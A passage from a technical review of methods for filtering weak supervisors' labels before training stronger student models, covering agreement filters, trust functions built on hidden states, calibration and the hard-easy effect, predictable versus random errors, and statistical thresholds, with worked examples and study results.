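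*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) documents in detail an agreement filter for human labels. The dataset, from the chip company Nvidia, records which of two responses to a request people prefer. Developers use such comparisons to train reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. Three to five annotators judged each pair independently, on a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no option for a tie.

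To filter the tasks, the researchers first found the three annotations closest to one another for each task, and dropped the task if these spanned more than two points. For example, a task with scores of −3, −1, 2 and 3 would be dropped because its closest three scores, −1, 2 and 3, span four points. This removed 10% of tasks. The researchers then averaged the three scores for each remaining task and dropped the 22% of these tasks whose average rounded to zero, such as one with scores of −1, −1 and 1.

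The two cuts left 7,118 pairs, or about 70% of the tasks. Agreement rose from 0.489 in the raw data to 0.843 after the first cut and 0.878 after the second, measured by a version of Cohen's kappa in which 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The rise in kappa is weaker evidence than it looks, because a filter that removes disagreement is bound to increase agreement. The filter's coverage is known, but nobody can calculate its purity without knowing which of two chatbot replies is actually better. Wang and colleagues found that annotators chose the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. People may favour whatever they read last, and annotators who share that habit would agree with one another more often.

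Annotators can disagree without any of them making a mistake. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that annotators' preferences diverged on about 39% of pairs in MultiPref, a preference dataset with four annotations per pair. An agreement filter drops a question of taste as readily as a question that one annotator misread.

Better annotators make agreement more informative. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (*HelpSteer3-Preference*, 2025) applied the same limit on disagreement to a larger dataset of 40,476 samples, but required annotators to have relevant degrees for science questions and work experience in software engineering for code. This should reduce the mistakes that all the annotators share, although it can't help with questions that are too hard even for specialists.

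### Difficulty ratings and automatic checks

A difficulty rating describes the problem rather than the answer. It may come from the people who wrote the problem, from how often others have solved it, or from a model's estimate. A filter that keeps every problem below some level of difficulty is a region filter. In the pool, keeping the easy problems gives 80% coverage and 95% purity, but you can't tell from the rating which of their labels are wrong. Also, a problem that people find easy may be hard for a model.

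Automatic checks examine the answer itself. A developer can run a program against a set of tests, put a solution back into an equation, or use a chess engine to evaluate a move. The result is usually pass or fail. These checks are especially valuable because they can catch errors that the supervisor repeats with complete confidence. But many tasks have no such check. *HelpSteer3-Preference* gives the example of writing an engaging story. A program can also pass every test and still fail on an untested case.

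Checks can also reject right answers. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) compared ways of correcting a model's most common answer to competition maths questions, including writing and running a program. Such corrections sometimes replace a right answer with a wrong one. When the correction came from running a program, different agreement thresholds gave similar overall gains in accuracy but different numbers of these new errors.

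Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, had the same difficulty when they measured how many of their retained labels were correct. On OMNI-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems, a program that compares mathematical expressions accepted 65% of the retained labels. A language model then reviewed the rejected labels, and those it accepted raised the total to 69%.

A filter's measured purity can be too low if the answer key is incomplete. The researchers' chess dataset, for example, lists a single best move for each puzzle and counts every other move as wrong. They used Stockfish, a strong chess engine, to evaluate the retained moves that differed from the listed one. Many were at least as good as the listed move, and 66% led to checkmate.

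### Training a model to predict correctness

Developers can combine these signals. A developer who has some correct labels can train a separate model to predict whether a given label is right, and that model learns which evidence is useful. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) trains a model to predict whether the student already knows the answer to a question. When the predicted probability is high, the student trains on its own answer. Otherwise, it trains on the weak supervisor's label, after a procedure that makes the labels of similar questions more alike.

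*Trust Functions* evaluates the supervisor's labels instead, using the supervisor's hidden state, a list of numbers that a language model computes internally at each token. These numbers may be a better guide to whether a label is correct than the supervisor's stated confidence. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' hidden states contain well-calibrated information about their accuracy along one direction, and that their stated confidence lies along another direction almost at right angles to it.

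Uzunoğlu and colleagues built the filter in four steps.

1. The supervisor answers problems from a source dataset that has correct labels, and the researchers mark each answer right or wrong.
2. They save the hidden state from the supervisor's last layer at the final token of each answer, and train a small neural network to predict the mark from it.
3. The supervisor answers problems from the target dataset, where the method uses no correct labels, and the network gives each answer a score between 0 and 1.
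4. The student trains on the answers with the highest scores.

The network is far smaller than the supervisor, which has to produce its answers anyway, so scoring them takes little extra compute. In a test on chess, the AUC was 0.96 when the network read the hidden state at the end of the answer, but only 0.74 when it read the one at the end of the question, before the supervisor had written anything. The hidden state at the end of the question can show that a puzzle looks hard, much as a difficulty rating does. By the end of the answer, it also carries information about the move the supervisor chose.

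The filter's performance varied by subject.

| Target problems | Source of correct labels | Supervisor | AUC | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World knowledge (five benchmarks) | MMLU | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| OMNI-MATH | MATH | Qwen3-1.7B | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| MATH | GSM8K | Gemma3-1B | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Chess puzzles | Other chess puzzles | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.91 | 0.95 |

The two maths rows have almost the same AUC but very different purities. The Gemma3-1B supervisor solves about 44% of MATH test problems, and the filter kept only the 500 best-scoring answers out of about 7,500. OMNI-MATH is much harder, so there were fewer correct answers to find. The world-knowledge average combines very different results, with an AUC above 0.99 on three of the five benchmarks but 0.76 on questions about social situations.

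To compare methods fairly, the researchers gave each one the same number of training examples. For world knowledge and OMNI-MATH, they used the target's correct labels to set that number, though not to choose the examples. A developer without those labels would need another way to set it, such as the paper's statistical rule, which requires only a small labelled sample.

### How the students did

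The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of students trained on four different sets of labels: randomly chosen supervisor labels, the supervisor labels with the highest computed confidence, the supervisor labels with the highest trust scores, and true labels.

| Supervisor and student | Test | Random | Confidence | Trust function | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B, OLMo2-7B | World knowledge | 69.3 | 69.2 | 73.7 | 73.8 |
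| Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-14B | World knowledge | 86.0 | 85.7 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B | AIME (competition maths) | 19.6 | 20.7 | 22.0 | 22.9 |
| Gemma3-1B, Llama3.1-8B | MATH | 43.0 | 41.3 | 51.1 | 51.7 |
| OLMo2-1B, OLMo2-13B | Chess | 38.3 | 40.7 | 41.5 | 54.5 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-14B | Chess | 38.1 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 39.9 |

The trust function beat random selection in every pairing the researchers tested. Students trained on filtered labels did significantly better than students trained on true labels in five of 21 comparisons and significantly worse in seven, with no clear difference in the other nine. The largest shortfalls were in chess with the OLMo2 supervisor, where the 13B student scored 13 points lower.

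The most persuasive maths result is on MATH, where Llama3.1-8B scored 45.8% before training. Training on random or confident labels lowered that score, while training on the labels selected by the trust function raised it. On AIME, even random labels raised the Qwen3-4B student from 10.9% to 19.6%, so less of any improvement there can be attributed to a filter. Earlier research had also found that Qwen models can improve at maths when training rewards have little to do with correctness, which is partly why the researchers ran the Llama test.

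The trust function's advantage over simpler signals was sometimes small. One simpler signal was the supervisor's confidence, measured after the researchers put five worked examples in front of each question. On world knowledge, the Qwen3 supervisor's students trained with this signal scored within about half a point of those trained with the trust function, and one scored slightly higher. Keeping labels that two supervisors agreed on gave the Qwen3-14B student 85.1%, less than random selection did.

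### Easier puzzles or cleaner labels

The trust function favoured chess puzzles with low difficulty ratings, so students trained on its selection might have done well because the puzzles were easier, not because the labels were cleaner. To separate the two explanations, Uzunoğlu and colleagues built a control set with the same mix of ratings but chose puzzles at random within each difficulty band. They report that its purity was about the same as that of ordinary random selection.

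In a second test, they kept the puzzles the trust function had chosen but replaced every move with the correct move from the dataset. This changed about 5% of the labels. The figures are again accuracy in percent.

| Student | Random | Random, matched difficulty | Trust function | Trust function's puzzles, true labels | Random puzzles, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 22.1 | 24.8 | 25.4 | 24.8 | 23.0 |
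| Qwen3-4B | 27.0 | 29.7 | 35.4 | 35.3 | 36.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.7 | 32.7 | 38.0 | 36.2 | 37.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 38.1 | 35.9 | 44.1 | 43.6 | 39.9 |

Easier puzzles account for 2.7 of the 3.3 points that the trust function gained over random selection for the smallest student, and 2.7 of the 8.4 points for the 4B student. They did not help the two largest students. Cleaner labels are the most likely explanation for most of the remaining gain.

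Correct labels may not be the only reason the trust function helps. When every label was true, the 14B student still scored 3.7 points higher after training on the trust function's puzzles than on random ones, so something about the selection besides label accuracy must have helped. The 4B and 8B students scored about a point lower with the trust function's puzzles than with random ones, and it's hard to say why their results differed from the 14B student's.

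### Where the correct labels come from

The trust function uses no correct labels from the target dataset, but it needs many from a related one, where they may be easier to get. In the chess tests, its AUC rose from 0.76 with 100 labelled puzzles to 0.84 with 1,000 and 0.96 with 50,000.

The two datasets must also be quite similar. A predictor trained on MMLU worked well on other multiple-choice benchmarks, with an average AUC of 0.92. Predictors trained on the benchmarks themselves had an AUC of 0.82, probably because they had far fewer examples to learn from. But a predictor trained on chess puzzles had an AUC of only 0.56 on multiple-choice questions, barely better than chance.

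If the target problems are too hard for people to label, a developer would have to train the predictor on easier ones, so the predictor would face the same jump in difficulty as the student. The OMNI-MATH test is a modest example, since its predictor was trained on the easier MATH problems. Of the answers the predictor selected from the Qwen3-1.7B supervisor, 80% were correct at the lowest difficulty level, compared with seven of 37 three levels higher.

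## Wrong labels that pass the filter

A threshold tells a developer how many errors to expect only if the reliability scores are calibrated. If s(x) is the score that the filter gives the label on problem x, this means that

p(ỹ = f(x) | s(x) = v) = v, for every score v.

If the fraction of correct labels at each score is at least equal to that score, and the developer keeps only labels that score t or higher, then at least a fraction t of the retained labels are correct. A threshold of 0.9 would therefore limit wrong labels to 10% of the retained set.

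Overconfident scores push the error rate above that limit. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave typical figures from earlier experiments. When people said they were 90% sure of an answer, they were right only about 75% of the time, and when they said they were certain, they were wrong about 20% of the time. A developer who kept answers with at least 90% confidence would expect no more than 10% errors but get 20% to 25%. Raising the threshold wouldn't help much, since keeping only the answers people were certain of would still leave about 20% errors.

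With some correct labels, a developer can measure this gap and adjust for it, for example by treating "90%" as 75%. But a score can be calibrated for the pool as a whole and still be badly wrong for the hard problems in it. Suppose that 200 labels have a score of 0.9 and 180 of them (90%) are correct. Of the 160 labels on easy problems, 156 are correct (97.5%), but of the 40 on hard problems, only 24 are correct (60%).

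*Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) describes a 1960 experiment in which five people listened to words through noise and rated how sure they were of what they had heard. All five seemed well calibrated when the researcher averaged over the words, but they tended to be overconfident about words that were hard to make out and underconfident about clear ones.

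### An imperfect filter on the pool

Suppose a filter works well on the easy problems in the pool of 1,000 but can't separate right labels from wrong ones on the hard problems.

| | Right labels kept | Wrong labels kept | Errors before filtering | Errors after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 684 of 760 | 4 of 40 | 5% | 0.6% |
| Hard | 30 of 120 | 20 of 80 | 40% | 40% |
| All | 714 of 880 | 24 of 120 | 12% | 3.3% |

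The filter keeps 738 labels and cuts the overall error rate from 12% to 3.3%. But 20 of the 50 hard labels it keeps are wrong, which is the same proportion as before filtering.

The effect of a filter on purity depends on how much more often it keeps right labels than wrong ones:

odds of a correct label after filtering = odds before × (share of right labels kept / share of wrong labels kept).

On easy problems, right labels outnumber wrong ones 19 to 1 before filtering. The filter keeps 90% of the right labels and 10% of the wrong ones, so the ratio rises ninefold to 171 to 1. On hard problems, it keeps 25% of both, so the ratio stays at 1.5 to 1. The filter is stricter on hard problems, but the labels it keeps there are no more accurate than before.

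Filtering was supposed to keep only labels that match the true rule, leaving only covariate shift. Here, nearly all the retained labels on easy problems do match it. On hard problems, the retained labels follow the supervisor's rule as closely as they did before filtering, so the concept shift remains. These are also the problems where the two rules differ most and where users most need the student to have learned the true rule.

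This barely changes the average because hard problems make up only 7% of the retained set. If the developer checked 100 retained labels at random, about three would be wrong and about seven would be on hard problems, too few to show a pattern. The developer would have to check the labels on hard problems separately, and would need correct answers to compare them with.

The trust functions that Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained showed a similar pattern on OMNI-MATH. They kept far fewer of the harder problems, and the labels they kept for those problems were much less accurate. The table covers two of the study's supervisors and counts a label as correct if either the maths-checking program or the language model accepted it.

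| Difficulty | Problems | Kept, Qwen3-1.7B | Correct | Kept, Qwen3-8B | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 335 | 239 | 80% | 261 | 85% |
| 2 to 3 | 343 | 106 | 67% | 146 | 73% |
| 3 to 4 | 224 | 20 | 65% | 44 | 70% |
| 4 to 5 | 957 | 37 | 19% | 57 | 42% |
| 5 to 6 | 890 | 14 | 21% | 53 | 45% |

The smaller supervisor's retained labels were 69% correct overall, but only about 20% correct in the two hardest bands, which contain two-thirds of the problems. Those bands had few retained labels, 37 and 14. The filter may still have helped, since the supervisor's unfiltered answers to these problems were probably worse. The larger supervisor's retained labels were more accurate in every band, but more than half of those in the two hardest bands were still wrong.

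### Human confidence on hard questions

The hard-easy effect is the tendency to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff ran the best-known experiments on it in the 1970s. Volunteers chose between two answers to a question and stated how likely their choice was to be right, from 50% to 100%.

On some almost impossible tasks, volunteers' confidence was unrelated to whether they were right. They guessed whether small drawings were by European or Asian children and were right 53% of the time. They also studied stock charts and predicted whether the price would be higher or lower in three weeks, and were right 47% of the time. On a handwriting task, people who had studied ten correctly labelled European and American samples identified 71% of new samples, while people who had studied unlabelled samples identified 51%. The group that had seen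 labels was also much better calibrated.

On general-knowledge questions, the best-informed volunteers were substantially underconfident about the easiest questions, and the worst-informed were substantially overconfident about the hardest. Volunteers lowered their confidence on harder questions, but not by enough. Across 16 experiments or parts of experiments, average confidence and accuracy had a 0.91 correlation, but accuracy ranged from 43% to 92% while average confidence ranged only from 65% to 86%.

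The researchers found essentially the same calibration when they gave 50 hard questions to one new group and 50 easy ones to another, so the effect wasn't just a result of mixing hard and easy questions in one test. Expertise made no difference to calibration once they controlled for accuracy. Psychology graduate students got 76% right on both psychology and general knowledge, and were no better calibrated on psychology.

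On hard problems, even labels given with complete certainty can often be wrong. Lichtenstein and colleagues cite a 1972 study in which people gave a probability to each of five ranges that a stock's movement might fall into. Only 40 of 7,896 forecasts put all the probability on one range, and 12 of those were right. A filter that accepted only completely certain forecasts would have kept 0.5% of them, and 70% of the labels it kept would have been wrong.

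Psychologists have disputed what causes the hard-easy effect. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, argued that researchers had paid too little attention to statistical effects in the data. One effect comes from the limits of the confidence scale. If nearly everyone gets a question right, confidence can hardly be too high, so most misjudgements will look like underconfidence. If most people get a two-choice question wrong, even the minimum confidence of 50% is too high. Another effect arises because overconfidence is defined as average confidence minus accuracy. If people get a few more questions wrong by bad luck, their accuracy falls and their measured overconfidence automatically rises.

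*The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence* (Merkle, 2009) works out mathematically when the effect appears and concludes that all types of judges show it in almost all cases. The effect is therefore weak evidence about how people think.

The effect can appear even in a judge who reasons well. *Relation between Belief and Performance in Perceptual Decision Making* and *Bayesian inference with incomplete knowledge explains perceptual confidence* study tasks in which a viewer decides which way a cloud of dots is moving. The experimenter knows how clear the motion is in each trial, but the viewer doesn't. A sensible viewer allows for every level of clarity that fits what they saw, so their confidence is too high on hard trials and too low on easy ones. The 200 labels with a score of 0.9 could come from such a judge, who is right 90% of the time overall but can't tell which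 problems are hard.

These statistical explanations change little for a developer, because wrong labels on hard problems still score high enough to pass whether or not the supervisor has a psychological bias. A more important objection in practice is that psychologists may have chosen more trick questions than people usually meet, which would exaggerate how often a confident answer is wrong. Harvey (1997) reviewed this debate and concluded that some overconfidence remains when the questions are representative. *Normative study of 500 general-knowledge of true-false questions for Russian young adults* (2024) found a marked hard-easy effect.

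The bad filter in the pool fails because its scores on hard problems don't separate right labels from wrong ones. Overconfidence alone would not have made it fail, because a developer could offset that with a higher threshold for hard problems. *The effect of clinical experience, judgment task difficulty and time pressure* found both faults among nurses in a realistic clinical simulation. The nurses were overconfident in hard judgements and underconfident in easy ones, and their confidence was a poorer guide to which judgements were correct when the judgements were hard.

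Trick problems are especially likely to produce confident errors. The problems in the Cognitive Reflection Test each suggest an obvious answer that is wrong. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents. In *Overconfidence in the Cognitive Reflection Test*, people who got such problems wrong were as confident as people who got general-knowledge questions right. Any confidence threshold low enough to admit typical correct answers to the general-knowledge questions would therefore also admit many wrong answers to the trick problems. People who solved the trick problems were even more confident, so a developer who could recognise these problems could remove some of the errors by setting a stricter threshold for them alone.

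Checking both confidence and agreement may not expose wrong labels. *From a Measure of Confidence* (2025) describes how people tend to be more confident in answers that many others share, even when those answers are wrong.

Confidence is sometimes a good guide to accuracy. Lichtenstein and colleagues found that weather forecasters were quite well calibrated, and a few studies suggested that practice can improve other people's calibration somewhat. But forecasters find out the next day whether it rained, and supervisors don't get that feedback when they label problems that nobody can check.

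### Language models' confidence on hard questions

Recent results for language models also suggest that confidence becomes less useful as problems get harder. For example, Ding found that GPT-4.1's most consistent answers to graduate-level science questions were only slightly more accurate than its answers overall.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues tested selecting labels by the supervisor's stated confidence. On chess, the OLMo2-1B supervisor found the listed move in 28.5% of puzzles, and its three students each did 0.4 to 0.7 points better with its most confident labels than with random ones. The Qwen3-0.6B supervisor found the listed move in only 6.9%. Four of its five students did 1.9 to 4.7 points worse with its most confident labels than with random ones, and the fifth did 4.8 points better. The two supervisors come from different model families, so accuracy may not be the only reason their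 students' results differed.

In maths, selecting OMNI-MATH labels by the supervisors' stated confidence gave results 0.1 to 0.9 points worse than random selection in all four pairings. Those gaps are small enough to be noise, but they are no evidence that stated confidence was useful. On the easier MATH problems, the Llama3.1-8B student scored 44.2% with the same method and 43.0% with random selection, both below its score before training.

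Trained filters can lose calibration too. Researchers often measure calibration with the expected calibration error, the average gap between the score and the actual accuracy. A trust function trained on MMLU had an error of about 0.03 on the Qwen3-0.6B supervisor's answers to five other multiple-choice benchmarks. In the transfer from easier to harder maths, the error was between 0.08 and 0.14. The change in difficulty may explain the larger error, but maths also differs from multiple-choice questions in other ways.

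A well-calibrated score doesn't always rank labels well. With the Qwen3-0.6B supervisor, the trust function's calibration error was 0.02 on questions about social situations and 0.11 on OMNI-MATH, but its AUC was lower on the social questions (0.76 versus 0.83).

### Random and predictable errors

A student can average out random errors, so they do less harm than predictable ones. Burns and colleagues used a series of artificial supervisors to test how much this difference matters.

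The experiment used SciQ, a set of science questions. Each question was run through a language model to get a list of the model's internal numbers. The supervisors and the student were simple linear classifiers trained on these numbers. A supervisor could use only the first part of each list, while the student could use all of it. The student could therefore reproduce any supervisor's answers exactly, including the wrong ones.

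In the first test, the supervisors labelled 13,000 questions and the student learned from those labels. It was hardly more accurate than its supervisors, and it agreed with their labels far more often than the labels were right, so it had copied many of their errors. For comparison, the researchers flipped some correct labels at random to give the same error rates. When trained on these labels, the student was substantially more accurate than the labels were.

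A third test combined the two kinds of error. The researchers added random errors to the labels of a supervisor that used 300 of the numbers. The student was nearly as accurate as the supervisor had been before the random errors were added. It had averaged out the random errors but learned the supervisor's own mistakes.

Burns and colleagues fine-tuned language models on sets of labels that had the same number of errors, but on different questions. When they put all the errors on the longest questions, an easy pattern to learn, the models quickly began to reproduce them. With random errors, the models often kept improving throughout training.

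The most extreme test made the supervisor's answer trivial to copy by adding a sentence to each question that stated it. On average, the students closed only 0.2% of the gap between the supervisor and a student trained on correct labels, compared with about 20% on the original questions. An extra training term that encourages the student to be confident in its own predictions closed about 80% of the gap on the original questions, but only 4.6% when the questions included the supervisor's answer.

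That set-up is artificial, because a student would not normally see the supervisor's answer in the question. It is still informative about the proposal, because a highly capable student may be able to work out the supervisor's answer without being shown it.

Filters can make the mix of errors worse, because many remove random errors better than consistent ones. Suppose a developer asks a supervisor each yes/no question five times and keeps the label only if all five answers match. On 100 questions where the supervisor makes a random slip 40% of the time, it will give five right answers to about eight (0.6⁵ = 7.8%) and five wrong answers to about one (0.4⁵ = 1.0%). The filter therefore keeps about nine labels, of which eight are correct. On 100 questions where the supervisor always falls for the same trick, its five answers always match, so the filter keeps all 100 wrong labels.

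If the 20 wrong hard labels in the pool that passed the filter all come from one kind of trick question, the retained set may contain nothing to contradict them.

### How a few errors can favour the supervisor's rule

As Christiano argued in *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, predictable errors give an advantage to a student that imitates its supervisor. A filter reduces that advantage but doesn't remove it unless the filter catches every predictable error.

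A simple calculation shows how large the advantage can be. Suppose training favours whichever rule allows the shortest complete description of the labels, measured in bits. The description has two parts: the rule itself, and the extra information needed to recover the labels from it. If a fraction ε of labels disagree with the rule and their positions look random, the extra information per label is

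H(ε) = −ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂ (1 − ε).

After the imperfect filter, 24 of the 738 labels differ from those the true rule gives, so ε is 3.3% and describing the labels with the true rule takes about 0.21 extra bits per label, or 153 bits in total. The supervisor's rule matches every label and needs no extra bits. The true rule therefore gives the shorter description only if stating it takes at least 153 fewer bits than stating the supervisor's rule.

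This margin grows with the amount of data, while the number of bits needed to state the rules stays the same. If the true rule were 1,000 bits simpler, it would lose its advantage after about 4,800 labels. If a better filter cut the error rate by a factor of ten, that would take about 32,000 labels. So better filtering increases the number of labels needed before the supervisor's rule has the advantage, but a large enough dataset will still reach that number.

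The calculation assumes that one rule can predict all the leaked errors. If the errors were random, no simple rule could predict them, so the supervisor's rule would need the same extra description length and have no advantage. Real training also differs from a search for the shortest description. A developer can stop training early, and Burns and colleagues found that students often became more accurate before they began to copy their supervisors' errors. The argument explains why training pushes a student to imitate the supervisor, but not how quickly a particular student will start doing so.

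A reader replying to Christiano's post raised a further difficulty with open-ended answers. Most questions have many correct answers in slightly different words, and the label records the words one person chose. A student can lower its loss by learning how that person thinks and writes, even if every label is correct. Christiano agreed that honest answering would not get the lowest loss without some change to the method. He suggested training on comparisons instead and penalising an answer only when it is clearly worse than another, though he thought this idea still had many problems.

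### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

A developer who can't remove every error can still try to limit how many get through. If the developer has correct answers for a sample of problems from the pool, they can measure the error rate among the labels that pass the filter and add a margin for bad luck. Uzunoğlu and colleagues do this with Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about how far the average of a sample is likely to be from the true average. For a threshold θ, the upper bound on the error rate is

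U(θ) = r(θ) + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n(θ)).

The calibration sample is the set of problems with known answers. In that sample, n(θ) is the number of labels that score at least θ, and r(θ) is the share of those labels that are wrong. The developer accepts a chance δ of failure, so δ = 0.05 gives 95% confidence. The developer chooses a target error rate and uses the lowest threshold whose upper bound on the error rate is no higher than the target.

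Suppose 500 calibration labels pass a threshold and 20 of them, or 4%, are wrong. At 95% confidence, the margin is √(ln 20 / 1,000), or about 5.5 points. The upper bound on the error rate is 4% + 5.5% = 9.5%, which would meet a target of 10%. If only 100 labels had passed, with the same 4% error rate, the margin would be 12.2 points and the upper bound would be 16.2%, which would miss the target.

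Even if none of the calibration labels that pass the filter are wrong, the rule needs 150 of them to guarantee an error rate below 10%, and about 15,000 to guarantee one below 1%. It needs so many for the lower target because Hoeffding's inequality gives a very loose bound when errors are rare. An exact binomial calculation would need only about 300 correct labels for the 1% target.

The researchers tried the rule on chess, with 3,000 calibration puzzles, a 10% error target and 90% confidence. The rule selected a threshold of 0.895, which retained 16.1% of the pool. The error rate among the retained labels was below 10% when checked against the known moves.

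This result does not have the full statistical guarantee because the formula is valid for a threshold chosen in advance, while the rule compares 3,000 thresholds and picks the most lenient one that seems to pass. Some may pass by luck. The standard correction divides δ by the number of thresholds, which makes the margin larger. After that correction, the lowest upper bound was 15.1%, so no threshold met the 10% target.

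Uzunoğlu and colleagues suggest two ways round this. A developer can compare fewer thresholds, such as 100, which needs a smaller correction. Alternatively, the developer can split the calibration sample, choose a threshold with one part and test it on the other. This needs more correct answers but no correction.

Even a full guarantee covers only the average error rate across the retained set. Suppose 500 calibration labels pass the imperfect filter on the pool, in the same proportions as before. About 16 would be wrong, so the 95% upper confidence bound on the error rate would be about 8.7%, and the filter would meet a 10% target. But only about 34 of the 500 labels would be on hard problems, and about 14 of those would be wrong.

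The guarantee would not cover a reweighted set either. If the developer gave the hard labels enough extra weight to restore them to 20% of the training mix, the effective error rate would rise from 3.3% to 8.5%.

A developer could instead apply the rule to hard problems separately. To meet the 10% target, at least 150 hard labels would have to pass the filter, and all of them would have to be correct. The filter keeps a quarter of the hard labels, so the developer would need correct answers to about 600 hard problems.

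The guarantee also applies only to problems like those in the calibration sample. Easy problems are the ones people can most readily answer correctly, so a developer might calibrate on those alone. In the pool, this would give an error rate of 0.6% and an upper bound of about 6% with 500 passing labels. But among labels on hard problems that pass the same threshold, 40% would be wrong.

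## What the filter throws away

The imperfect filter drops 262 of the pool's 1,000 labels, and 166 of those are correct. It discards 14% of the easy problems and 75% of the hard ones. The student then has fewer examples, and those are less like the hard problems users will bring. A developer can often make up for the smaller number by collecting more problems, but the same filter would again discard most of the hard ones.

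### The cost of fewer examples

In *Training Subset Selection for Weak Supervision*, Lang, Vijayaraghavan and Sontag (2022) studied whether more accurate labels justify training on fewer examples. In weak supervision, experts write simple rules instead of labelling examples by hand. One rule might label any review containing "good" as positive and abstain on the rest. Conflicts between rules are then settled by a method such as majority vote. At the time, developers normally trained on every example the rules could label.

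The paper includes a bound on how much worse a student can be than the best classifier available to it. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the bound is

1/(1 − α − γ) × √(C / (N q)).

Here α is the share of "positive" labels that are wrong, γ is the share of "negative" labels that are wrong, N is the number of labels, and q is the less common label's share of them. C is larger when the student is more flexible. Filtering removes errors, which shrinks the first factor, but it also removes examples, which enlarges the second.

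The table applies this to the reliability score that separated the pool's labels fairly well, and assumes that both answers are equally common and equally likely to be wrong.

| Lowest score kept | Labels kept | Wrong labels | Bound, relative to no filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 12% | 1.00 |
| 0.6 | 900 | 7.8% | 0.95 |
| 0.8 | 750 | 4% | 0.95 |
| 0.9 | 500 | 2% | 1.12 |

A moderate threshold helps slightly. The strictest one does harm, even though its labels are the cleanest, because it halves the training set.

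The bound holds only if, among examples with the same true answer, the supervisor's errors are unrelated to the features the student uses. Lang and colleagues were thinking of cases such as chest X-rays, where the labeling rules use the doctor's notes and the student uses only the image. A supervisor who makes mistakes mainly on hard problems breaks this assumption, so the table shows only the loss from having fewer examples.

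In an appendix to their 2023 paper, Burns and colleagues describe training strong students on only the 5% to 20% of examples in each class about which the weak supervisor was most confident. The supervisors' confidence was usually well calibrated, but this filtering helped only when the labels were very poor, around 60% accurate, and stopped being useful at around 70% to 80%. They saw this on both language tasks and chess puzzles, in preliminary experiments that they hadn't fully tuned.

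The bound suggests one possible reason. Keeping a tenth of the labels makes its second factor about 3.2 times larger. If 60% of the labels are right, the first factor is 5. It would drop to 1 if every kept label were right, so the bound would still fall by more than a third. If 80% are right, the first factor is only 1.67, and the bound would nearly double even if every kept label were right. The bound is an upper limit on error, and a pretrained student may need far fewer examples than it implies, so the match with the experiments could be partly luck.

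Later filters removed less data and did better. Guo and Yang's entropy filter, which kept half the questions, improved students on HellaSwag and ETHICS even though the supervisor was already right about 80% of the time. The trust functions of Uzunoğlu and colleagues also did well, but every method in that study was given the same number of examples, so the study only compared good selections with bad ones of equal size. A developer deciding whether to filter has to compare a small clean set with the whole noisy one.

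### Choosing a subset with the cut statistic

Lang and colleagues selected examples with the cut statistic, an older method for finding mislabelled data. It relies on the idea that similar examples usually have the same answer, and it can rank examples without any correct labels.

1. A pretrained model, such as the language model BERT, turns each example into a list of numbers.
2. The method links each example to its 20 nearest neighbours, with more weight on closer ones.
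3. A link counts as "cut" if the examples at its two ends have different labels. The method adds up the weights of each example's cut links.
4. It compares this total with the total expected if labels fell at random in their overall proportions, and divides the difference by the standard deviation. The result is a Z-score.
5. The developer keeps the fraction of examples with the lowest Z-scores.

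Suppose an example has 20 equally close neighbours and half of all labels are positive. If labels were random, an average of 10 neighbours would have a different label from the example, with a standard deviation of about 2.2. If only 2 neighbours differ, the example's Z-score is (2 − 10)/2.2, or about −3.6, and the filter will probably keep it. If 12 differ, the score is about 0.9 and the filter will probably remove it.

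The researchers tested the method on seven text datasets, with two student models and five ways of combining the rules. They chose the fraction to keep, from 10% to 100%, by measuring accuracy on a separate set of correctly labelled examples. Average accuracy improved in 61 of the 70 combinations, and the mean gain was 3.65 points. The largest gain was on a task about relations between words, where accuracy rose from 72% to 91%.

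The separate set averaged more than 2,500 correctly labeled examples, even though the method is meant to avoid needing correct labels. In the tests that used majority voting, choosing the fraction to keep with only 100 such examples brought broadly similar gains. Without any, keeping 60% was the best fixed choice and had a median gain of 1.7 points.

The quality of the numbers used to find neighbours in the first step also mattered. On IMDb film reviews, with majority-vote labels, a BERT student scored 78.3% without selection and 81.9% with it. When the researchers computed neighbours with a version of BERT already trained on sentiment in another dataset, the student reached 87.2%.

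The filter misses errors that neighbouring examples share. If a supervisor always falls for one kind of trick question, and those questions sit close together, few of their links are cut and the wrong labels pass. Lang and colleagues also tried replacing suspicious labels with the neighbours' majority label, which would have kept every example, but this largely failed. They point out that if most labels near the boundary between two answers are wrong, relabelling makes the data worse, while dropping those examples does no further damage.

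They acknowledge that their selection may keep only "easy" examples. They think weak supervision already had this problem, since rules based on the words "good" and "bad" never label a review containing neither. They recommend testing the student on correctly labelled examples from the full range of problems, and separately on vulnerable groups where the stakes are high.

### Which problems go missing

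Training on everything doesn't give hard problems their full influence either. Zhu, Liu and Liu (2020) showed in *A Second-Order Approach to Learning with Instance-Dependent Label Noise* that noise reduces the influence of badly labelled examples, because right and wrong labels pull the student in opposite directions and partly cancel out. Their analysis uses a training loss designed to resist noise and assumes that errors are random within each group of examples. A group's influence is then proportional to 1 minus the sum of its two error rates.

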